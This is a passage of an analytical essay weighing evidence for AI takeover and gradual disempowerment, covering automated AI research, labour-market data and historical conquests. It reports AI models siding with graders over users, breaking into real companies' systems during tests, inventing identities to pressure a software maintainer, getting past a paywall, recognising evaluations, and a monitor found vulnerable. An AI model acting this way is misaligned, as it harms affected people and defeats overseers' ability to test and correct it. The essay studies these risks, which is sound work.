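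Google DeepMind's position has become less clear. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This may reflect a real change over a few weeks, or he may have spoken more loosely in an interview than the lab would in a technical finding.

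### One doubling or a loop

An intelligence explosion needs more than one doubling, because each speed-up has to lead to the next. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes ordinary exponential growth, where the growth rate stays constant, from recursive self-improvement, where the rate could itself rise as capability rises. Mathematically, a rate that rises this way leads to infinite capability in finite time, but real systems run into limits long before that, and growth slows into an S-shaped curve. According to the study, nobody knows where those limits lie for automated AI research, which has only just begun.

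Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is important for anyone worried about a self-improvement loop, but Anthropic redacted the details on bottlenecks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might. Anthropic writes that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

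Cotra's argument that easy ideas run out gives some reason to think AI's help is already growing, since a constant amount of help would not sustain a doubled pace for long. But help that grows just fast enough to offset harder problems does not produce an explosion. If a second measurement in a year found progress at four times the old rate, that would be hard to explain without a feedback loop. If progress were still at twice the old rate, AI would have made research faster without setting off an explosion.

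### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 AI researchers how they thought the automation of AI research would unfold. They invited 182 people and held the interviews in August and September 2025, before most of this acceleration. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

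Seventeen described roughly the same progression, which the study divides into three stages:

1. *Research speed-up.* AI tools make every researcher faster, but human oversight limits the pace.
2. *Collaboration.* AI handles parts of a project by itself while people set the direction.
3. *Full loop automation.* AI carries out complete research cycles without people.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with the milestones in *AI 2027*, much of the order follows from the definitions. AI could hardly run a whole research cycle before it could handle any part of one. The border between the first two stages is also vague. The study illustrates both with quotes from the same participant, who expected a tool that would make coding five times faster in the first stage and described one that would make the participant three to five times faster in the second.

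The participants' shared expectation could still be informative because they know the work, but they may agree because they have read the same things. Field and colleagues found seven of them through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. They also gave participants a definition of "intelligence explosion" in which AI builds better AI, faster each time, until the process needs no people. Nearly everyone was willing to discuss an explosion as the natural consequence of automating research, but participants disagreed about whether it would be, which is the question that needs evidence. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who might have seen more of the evidence or might have joined those companies because they already expected such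 growth.

Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. If the models stay internal, outsiders would depend on inspections like METR's to learn about them, with whatever redactions the company wanted.

### From training to unwanted aims

Faster research leads to a takeover only if the resulting systems pursue goals their developers don't share. Researchers have known for years that training can produce systems like this, including a game-playing agent that ignored the coin it was trained to collect. It is harder to tell whether more training makes a model prioritize its score over the people it works for.

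A good answer, such as a working program, usually satisfies both the user and the *grader*, the program or model that scores a model's work during training. When it satisfies both, nobody can tell from the answer which one the model was trying to satisfy.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards high scores. The run included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, so it could not satisfy both. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones.

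This experiment comes closer to an observed transition than most evidence about AI takeovers. It compared the same model at successive points, so it shows which state came first, and the later versions differed only in having had more of the same training. It therefore avoids the snapshot problem that anthropologists face.

The result still comes from one run of one model. Companies add safety training before they release a model, and that might reduce the tendency or merely hide it. The behavior is also far from a takeover. A model whose goal is a high score on its current task will cheat if it can, but it has no reason to control a factory. Bostrom's argument about hiding and waiting applies only if the model's goal extends beyond the task, for example to its scores over the coming years. Controlling whoever assigns those scores might then serve its goal. The experiment measured whose wishes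 the model followed and did not test how far ahead its goals extended.

### Break-ins during security tests

In the summer of 2026, AI models repeatedly broke into real companies' systems while their developers were testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reviews four cases involving Claude. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents with their own models (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

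Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned even though the models had been misinformed, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

The models in these events did several things that a seizure of power would involve. They got into protected systems without anyone directing each step, and they carried on when they had reason to stop. But the testers had asked them to break into computers, so the break-ins can't show whether models with other goals would also seek access, as instrumental convergence predicts.

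Two other incidents, both summarised by Bot Mutiny, come a little closer. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure the real maintainer of a software project into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. During an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude got past a paywall to fetch vote counts from the state of Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. It fetched only aggregate totals, not individual voters' records. This is a very small step toward a takeover, but the model did overcome a barrier because doing so helped with an unrelated task.

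None of these cases shows any sign that a model kept what it had gained or used it to gain more. Each of the known break-ins ended. Evidence of a transition from misbehaviour to power would be, for example, a model that stole a password in March, used it to rent computers in April, and was running copies of itself on them in May. More break-ins like the known ones would show that models misbehave often and would be a good reason for better security, but they would not show that misbehaviour builds up into control.

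In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

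If the models are safe because they are weak, faster research removes that protection. This is a serious argument for connecting acceleration to danger, and it doesn't depend on any model having seized anything, but it is still an argument rather than an observation. More capable models might also come with better safeguards, and METR's review of the July models cannot show whether those safeguards will improve as fast as the models.

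### When a model recognises a test

Believers in Bostrom's covert phase can respond to the missing evidence by arguing that people would see only small, clumsy misbehaviour and never the dangerous kind.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in the February edition of the international safety report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that when it tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

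Passing a safety test can be much weaker evidence that a model is harmless if a dangerous model could recognise the test. Suppose evaluators think a model is equally likely to be harmless or to be hiding dangerous aims, and a harmless model passes their test 99% of the time. If a model with dangerous aims can't recognise the test and passes only 40% of the time, a pass should raise the evaluators' confidence that the model is harmless from 50% to 71%. If it recognises the test and passes 98% of the time, a pass should raise their confidence to barely more than 50%.

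The 96% figure doesn't show which of these situations evaluators are in, because a model can consider that it is in a test without changing what it does. How often the model has the same thought during ordinary work also matters. If it suspects a test 96% of the time there too, it can't tell tests from ordinary work, and a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will behave well nearly always. If it suspects a test in only 2% of ordinary work, its good behaviour in tests is a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary work.

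Anthropic had told the models involved in the summer's break-ins that they were in a simulation, and they gave too little weight to signs that they were not. If anything, believing they were in a test seems to have made them careless rather than cautious, perhaps because they thought nothing real was at stake.

### Could any observation count against a covert phase?

Even if a model's good behaviour is only weak evidence against hidden aims, it is not evidence for them. If defenders of the theory treat spotless behaviour as a sign that a model is hiding its aims and break-ins as a sign that it is dangerous, no possible record could count against the theory, and they are no longer making a claim about the world.

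They can avoid this by saying in advance what a patient, power-seeking model would not do. For instance, it would not break into several companies in one summer without trying to hide the break-ins, because its developers might then retrain it. The four Claude incidents are therefore weak evidence against the idea that those particular models were biding their time. The evidence is weak because a model that expects to be replaced might act early, and a model can be reckless in one setting and calculating in another. The incidents also give no reason to worry less about simple recklessness.

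If the ability to hide improves gradually, as most abilities do, a covert phase should also begin with some models trying to deceive their overseers before they are good at it, and getting caught. Several generations of increasingly capable models with no such failures would be evidence against a covert phase, provided that people were looking properly. Inadequate monitoring is a real problem at the moment. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks probing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says that it has patched the ones that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

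Evaluators could measure how well they detect hidden aims. One group could train 50 models to pursue a hidden aim and mix them with 50 ordinary ones, and another group could try to identify the ones with the hidden aim. If the second group caught 45 of the 50 and wrongly flagged only a few ordinary models, a clean result on a new model would be good evidence that it had no hidden aim, but if the group caught only five, the result would be almost no evidence. The test would still use models that people had trained to hide their aims, and a model that had learned to do so by itself might be harder to catch.

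## Evidence on human dependence and influence as AI spreads

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI system to hide its aims, so its early stages should be easier to observe. It depends on three transitions: people who use AI come to rely on it, their reliance reduces their influence, and a loss of influence in one domain, such as the economy, causes a loss in another, such as politics. Researchers now have large datasets on how people use AI and on whom companies hire, but very little data on how people's influence changes.

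### What 1.5 million conversations contained

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors also co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment with Kulveit.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly describe the forest as degraded scrubland, pressure the person into ranking economic needs above the environment, or draft a public comment that misstates the person's position.

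Disempowerment, as Sharma and colleagues define it, differs from losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. By their definition, a prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values is empowered, while a president who believes a chatbot's false briefing is partly disempowered, even though the president keeps the powers of the office.

Transcripts rarely show what a user values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out conversations where disempowerment was unlikely to be an issue, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely, including reliance on the AI.

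More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That standard is loose on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones.

Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
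| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

For beliefs, "severe" includes confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. For actions, it means the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. Moderate cases, where users regularly hand over some significant decisions, are about 50 times as common.

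The rates depend heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. At these rates, if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

Sometimes the transcript suggested that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and often acted on them, for example by ending relationships. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. The true figures are probably higher, since a user who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude.

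In most of these conversations, Claude didn't push the user towards anything. Users asked what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. This fits the idea that people hand over control voluntarily, although asking a chatbot for personal advice, such as how to word a breakup, doesn't mean giving up power over the economy or the state.

### Ratings and the rise over time

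Users, who can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down, rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept giving good ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

If companies trained their models to win approval, these ratings could create a loop in which models encourage dependence, users reward them for it and training reinforces the behavior. Sharma and colleagues tested one link in this loop by using a preference model, which scores answers during training, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so this preference model didn't drive the loop or correct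 the problem.

They also classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 to look for a trend. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase unfolded over several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within those topics.

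Users may have become more comfortable talking to Claude about personal problems, or the mix of conversations that people rate may have changed. Suppose 100 rated conversations include five worrying ones and 40 complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model prevents 30 of those complaints, the worrying share rises from 5% to about 7% without any change in how people use AI. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations and don't attribute the rise to any one of them.

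Sharma and colleagues suggest how such conversations might lead to a wider loss of control. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous AI systems. If those teams outperform people working alone, but their output reflects their human members' values less and less, more of the economy and culture will drift away from human values. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure the output of such teams or their success against rivals. Sharma and colleagues also say that the loss Kulveit's group describes would be more permanent and structural, and could occur with or without much situational disempowerment. Low rates in the Claude data are therefore only weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, and rising rates would be only weak evidence for it.

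### From use to reliance

The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow anyone from occasional use to dependence. Conversations with signs of reliance had more potential for disempowerment, but a personal crisis could cause both.

Experiments give better evidence for a smaller claim, that AI can influence what people write. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with the help of language models that favoured one opinion, and the opinions in their texts shifted. The study doesn't show that people would later struggle to write without AI.

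*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how a person's reliance on an AI adviser might grow. The model is not based on data. The AI can only talk, and reliance is the share of the person's behaviour that follows its advice. If, in each round, the person starts following the advice in 10% of their remaining independent behaviour and 5% of their existing reliance fades, reliance levels off at two-thirds. It approaches 100% only if none of it fades. So even if use always increases reliance, people could still keep a good deal of independence.

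Oberman also models an adviser that earns approval in every round. Whether it does best by making the person more reliant depends on how much it values later rounds. In one example, building reliance benefits the adviser in a session of 16 rounds but not in one of 15. Erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive but doesn't undo earlier losses. If the model is right, companies partly determine whether use leads to reliance by choosing how long an assistant remembers its users and what it is rewarded for.

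Oberman gives the example of a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions and a year later can't find the way alone. Sharma and colleagues use a similar example to make the opposite point. They say a navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered. They care whether people end up acting on their own values, while Oberman measures power by what people could still secure for themselves whatever the adviser told them.

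Oberman's measure is more relevant to gradual disempowerment. A ministry that received honest, accurate advice from an AI system would score well on Sharma and colleagues' measure, even if none of its officials could run the ministry without the system. Someone would have to switch the system off for a week to find out whether the ministry had become dependent on it.

### Losing influence to someone else's assistant

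People can also lose influence without relying on AI. For example, a manager's AI assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms, leaving colleagues who have never used one with less control over their day.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in small simulated grid worlds where a user and a bystander try to reach their goals while an AI assistant moves boxes around. They trained the assistant to give the user as much influence as possible over what happened next. They then measured how strongly the bystander's actions still affected the bystander's future, and compared this with a reference assistant that had not learned to help the user.

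The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions. A more capable assistant didn't always make this worse, and the result depended strongly on the assistant's objective.

These percentages come from grids that researchers designed to study the problem, so they don't show how often it happens in offices. The simulated bystanders also can't complain, change jobs or get an assistant of their own. But the experiment shows that the order "use, then reliance, then lost influence" isn't necessary. Measuring only AI's effects on its users would miss people who lose influence because others use it.

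### Fewer jobs for young workers

The best figures on AI's social effects come from the labour market. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with. They found no widespread job losses, but young workers in the more exposed occupations had fallen behind in employment.

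Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. It grew by about 10% for people the same age in the other three-fifths. If both groups started at 100, they would now be at 89 and 110, so the first is 19% below the second. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Most of the gap comes from companies hiring fewer young workers rather than from young workers losing their jobs, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

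The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist workers, as one would expect if AI were responsible. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or account for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before generative AI was widely used. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their findings as patterns rather than estimates of AI's effect.

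*Generative AI* (2026), a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, also found that French companies were hiring fewer young people. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the researchers combined administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of how firms use AI, and had a language model rate which occupations were most exposed to AI. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed.

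The number of young people leaving permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. Suppose a company used to hire 100 people a year and lose 100. If it now hires 72 and loses 77, its workforce shrinks by only five a year, but young applicants find far fewer openings. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

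There is less reason to blame AI in Canada, where Statistics Canada found little evidence that it was behind a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics noted in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A weak economy would reduce hiring in both kinds of jobs. The three countries may really differ, or their researchers may have measured exposure and hiring differently.

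Companies' expectations are no clearer. In a euro-area survey discussed by the Banque de France (2026), manufacturers and service companies that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. AI may help companies grow, or growing companies may be able to afford more AI. In a separate survey, French firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies can't yet determine the total effect.

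### Why a hiring gap is not a loss of power

A 24-year-old who can't find work as a translator has lost an opportunity and perhaps a lot of income. But that person can still take another job, and employment of young Americans has grown in occupations less exposed to AI. They can also still vote and join a party. To show a loss of political influence, researchers would need evidence that governments had become less responsive to the people affected.

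Economic power is closer to what these studies measure, because workers gain influence when employers need them. If employers needed them less, one would expect both pay and hiring to fall. So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues see the effect mainly in employment and not in base pay, though base pay excludes bonuses and shares. Where AI complements workers, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced staff, and those workers may have more bargaining power than before.

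This could change as experienced workers retire. Companies that stop training beginners will eventually run short of experienced people, and may then have to either pay a great deal for the few who remain or give the work to AI. If they choose AI, the hiring gap would be an early stage in people's loss of economic power. But the shortage could equally lead companies to start hiring beginners again.

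Labour's share of national income, which Kulveit and colleagues put at close to 60% in the United States, is too coarse a measure to settle this. If young workers in exposed jobs earned 2% of all wages and lost 19% of that income, labour's share would fall by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Ordinary changes in profits or oil prices could hide such a fall. A large and lasting fall would be more informative, but researchers would still have to find out whether AI caused it and who received the income instead.

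### Decisions handed to AI and taken back

The workplace evidence shows changes in workers' duties more clearly than any loss of authority. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* describes an April 2026 report by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. In the uses of AI it examined, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The report found no consistent change in the skills they needed.

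A supervisor can have more influence than an operator or almost none, depending on whether they understand the system well enough to notice a mistake and can stop it without being punished for the delay. According to EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in August 2026 that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may pay less attention, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. If so, companies could keep a person in charge of every decision while that person's approval became a weaker check on the system. A company could test for this by inserting deliberate errors among the requests and recording how many the supervisors caught each month.

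Sharma and colleagues mention that some members of the British House of Commons appear to use chatbots to write speeches. A speech may look the same whether the politician asked the chatbot to polish an argument, which delegates very little, or asked it what to argue, which delegates a political judgement.

Organisations have also taken work back from AI. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later, its chief executive admitted that service quality had suffered, and the company started recruiting people again, though it kept the assistant. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The workers' union objected that calls were increasing, and the bank apologised and reversed the cuts.

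Governments can be slow to notice when an automated system makes mistakes. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, introduced in the mid-2010s, used a computer program much simpler than modern AI to estimate whether people had been overpaid welfare. The government wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. It conceded only in 2019, during a court case, that this way of calculating debts was unlawful, and it later repaid the money.

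These reversals show that handing over a task doesn't always lead to dependence. But in each case, the organisation could still find people to do the work, and customers, a union or a court could see that something was wrong. Reversals also attract news coverage that a company quietly becoming dependent on AI doesn't, so such stories can't show which outcome is more common.

### How fast institutions change

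In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how quickly AI has effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Much of the work of running an institution is open-ended, so this gap would slow the transitions that gradual disempowerment depends on.

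Genre and Parpais (2026), of the Banque de France, provide some support for this view. They analysed a survey of about 7,000 firms from early 2026. About two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, but only 31% of the firms using it said they had already seen productivity gains. They conclude that the main challenge is now less adopting AI than getting lasting improvements from it.

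The usual reply is that competition, which drives the handover in the account by Kulveit's group, will shorten the delay. New companies can also build themselves around AI without having to reorganise old departments. This reply is strong where delegation clearly benefits firms, but the 31% suggests many firms don't yet see a clear benefit. Firms expect larger gains over the next three years, so repeating the survey in 2029 would be a good test.

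Competition also doesn't affect all institutions equally. A retailer can lose its customers to a rival within a few years, but a tax office has no competitors. The economy might therefore come to depend on AI long before the state does. The delay would give governments time to respond while they still needed their own officials, unless the companies had already gained enough influence to stop them from responding.

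### Measuring a link between domains

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, its role in major corporate decisions, how much cultural content it produces, and its use in policymaking and the law, but they don't specify what levels should prompt action. These figures would show how far AI had spread in each domain, but all four could rise together simply because AI was getting better and cheaper. They also measure what AI does rather than what people can still do, so they would need companion figures, such as how often officials overrule AI advice and whether an agency can work without AI.

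To test whether losing economic influence causes people to lose political influence, researchers could record each year how much paid work AI had replaced in 100 regions, and how often each region's elected representatives voted as most of their constituents wanted. Suppose this agreement started at 60% everywhere, then fell to 45% only in the regions where AI had replaced the most work. If the fall came after the job losses, it would be good evidence for a link. The researchers would also need to check regions that had lost jobs for other reasons, such as a mine closing. A similar fall there would mean that unemployment weakens people's political influence whatever its cause.

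Some of the necessary data already exists. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues work, updates its main employment results every month. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research institutions run their own studies on Claude usage data. V-Dem's experts rate political institutions in most countries every year. But each project covers only one domain, and none was set up to test whether a loss of human influence in one domain leads to a loss in another.

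Researchers could study how people's political influence changes as AI spreads by comparing euro-area countries over the coming years. The Banque de France found that in countries where firms had invested more in AI, firms also tended to plan more investment, which may widen the gaps between countries. Researchers would need to record people's political influence now, before those gaps grow.

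## What history shows about gradual gains of power

Nobody has recorded the later transitions of an AI takeover, but people have taken power over other people many times, and historians can often date each step. Those cases might supply the missing observations, but only if there is evidence that one step helped cause the next and the same cause could also operate when an AI system is gaining power.

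### The East India Company in Bengal

English merchants set up the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. By 1772 it was governing Bengal, one of the richest provinces of the Mughal Empire. Few takeovers look more gradual, since the Company first traded in Bengal with its rulers' permission and gained its powers one at a time.

In 1717 the Mughal emperor exempted the East India Company's trade in Bengal from customs duties. Company officials stretched this privilege by giving passes to Indian merchants, who then paid no duty either, and Bengal's ruler, the nawab, lost revenue. In 1756 a new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, ordered the Company to stop strengthening its fortifications. It refused, and he captured its settlement at Calcutta. The Company sent troops from Madras under Robert Clive, who retook Calcutta in January 1757 and then joined a plot against the nawab.

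At the Battle of Plassey in June 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company had about 3,000 men, two-thirds of them Indian, against the nawab of Bengal's 50,000 or so. Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals, had conspired with the Company and kept his soldiers out of the fighting. The Company won and made Mir Jafar nawab. Three years later it replaced him with Mir Qasim, who proved less obedient and went to war with it. Mir Qasim and his allies, including the Mughal emperor, lost at Buxar in 1764. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and in 1772 the Company took over the administration as well.

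| Step | How it helped bring about the next | What came from outside the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-free trade (1717) | It gave the Company wealth to defend and a lasting quarrel with the nawabs | The Mughal Empire was already breaking up |
| Loss and recapture of Calcutta (1756–57) | It brought Clive and an army to Bengal | The nawab was new and inexperienced, and also feared an Afghan invasion |
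| Plassey (1757) | It produced a dependent nawab and money for soldiers | Powerful people in Bengal already wanted to remove the nawab |
| Buxar (1764) | It left the emperor too weak to refuse the Company the taxes | Mir Qasim chose to fight |
| Tax collection (1765) | It paid for a regular army and gave the Company a reason to run the province | A famine in 1769–70 exposed the failings of divided rule |

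The later links are much stronger than the first. Plassey brought in money, the money paid for soldiers, and the soldiers won the battle that brought in the taxes. Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, compares the Company with the Indian states that were fighting over the same revenue. Most of those states shrank as they fought, because they had to give their commanders tax concessions and land rights to keep them fighting. Only the Company raised its revenue while fighting. Roy attributes this partly to geography, since land in the Ganges floodplains may have been up to four times as productive as land in the dry interior. The Company's policy of offering landlords property rights they could sell, in return for their compliance, also helped.

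This comparison is useful because it includes the states that lost. One state used its gains from war to fund more wars, but war ruined most of the others, so winning some battles wasn't enough to start a self-reinforcing loop.

Trading rights rarely led to rule. The Dutch traded at Nagasaki for more than two centuries without governing any part of Japan. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughals in the 1680s, when their empire was strong, and lost. By 1757 the empire was far weaker, and the Company had not caused most of that decline.

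The East India Company's victory at Plassey also depended partly on luck. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2020), on William Dalrymple's history of the Company, credits the victory more to Mir Jafar's betrayal than to European weapons, and says the Jagat Seths, a banking family, instigated the plot. The Lowy Institute's *Book review* of the same history adds that Bengali bankers paid the Company more than £4 million. It also argues that an alliance of Indian powers would have completely defeated the Company in the 1780s had it held together.

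The Company's rise also didn't follow a master plan. Roy notes that for at least thirty years after Plassey, mainstream British politicians condemned conquest as against a trading company's interests. Many of those who gave the Company power had short-term reasons. The bankers wanted a different nawab, and Mir Jafar wanted the throne. They expected to use the Company, but by the time they realized it was using them, it had the army and the money. The nawabs kept their title for generations after losing their power, much as the English king's name stayed on the customs service.

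This resembles gradual disempowerment, but the two biggest steps required battles, and the loss, though very long, wasn't permanent. The British government took India from the Company in 1858, and Bengal left British rule in 1947.

### Three fast conquests

Other conquests took only a few years. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) uses three of them to challenge the idea that an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

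- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled the capital, Tenochtitlán, through him. A revolt drove the Spaniards out in 1520, but they returned and captured the city in 1521.
- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. After promising that he came in peace, he ambushed the emperor, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. The Spaniards ruled through puppets while they put down rebellions, which took until 1572.
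- Afonso de Albuquerque had about a thousand European soldiers in most of his battles. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

All three were far from home, heavily outnumbered and often fighting rivals from their own side. Their technology was better than their enemies', but Kokotajlo thinks the advantage was not overwhelming, and some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo therefore also credits their skill in strategy and diplomacy. The Spaniards and Portuguese had gained experience in earlier conquests, while the people they attacked had never met such invaders. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and gone home.

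If this is right, an AI system might need only a moderate advantage in software, planning and persuasion, and some people willing to work with it. It wouldn't need godlike technology. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict in which the winning side relies on AI advisers, which end up ruling in practice and use the people who obey them to control the rest. He calls the historical cases suggestive but says they prove nothing about AI.

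#### Disease

The most common objection is that smallpox, rather than Spanish cunning, destroyed the American empires. A university textbook, Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, says the epidemic helped Cortés take Tenochtitlán as much as military resources and strategy did. In Peru, smallpox had killed the previous emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to the civil war he exploited.

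Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success. In Mexico, smallpox arrived after Cortés had entered the capital and captured the emperor, and it killed his local allies as well as his enemies. Even if disease killed 90% of a population of 500,000, a force of 500 invaders would still be outnumbered 100 to one.

That calculation assumes that a society which loses 90% of its people keeps 10% of its strength. Critics say it may keep much less, because the dead include commanders, officials and farmers, and the survivors can no longer organise a defence. Kokotajlo at one point limited the conclusion to times of "chaos and disruption", but dropped this limit after reading three long histories of the period.

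Europe after the Black Death could help settle whether disease explains the conquests of Mexico and Peru. Disease would look like a major cause if small bands of outsiders often seized European kingdoms in the 1350s, but if they hardly ever did, something else must explain the conquests.

#### Local allies

By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the final siege of Tenochtitlán. The Spaniards were therefore about 1% of the attacking force, and the war was largely a rebellion by the Aztecs' neighbours and subjects. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, another textbook account, also lists divisions within both empires among the causes historians emphasise.

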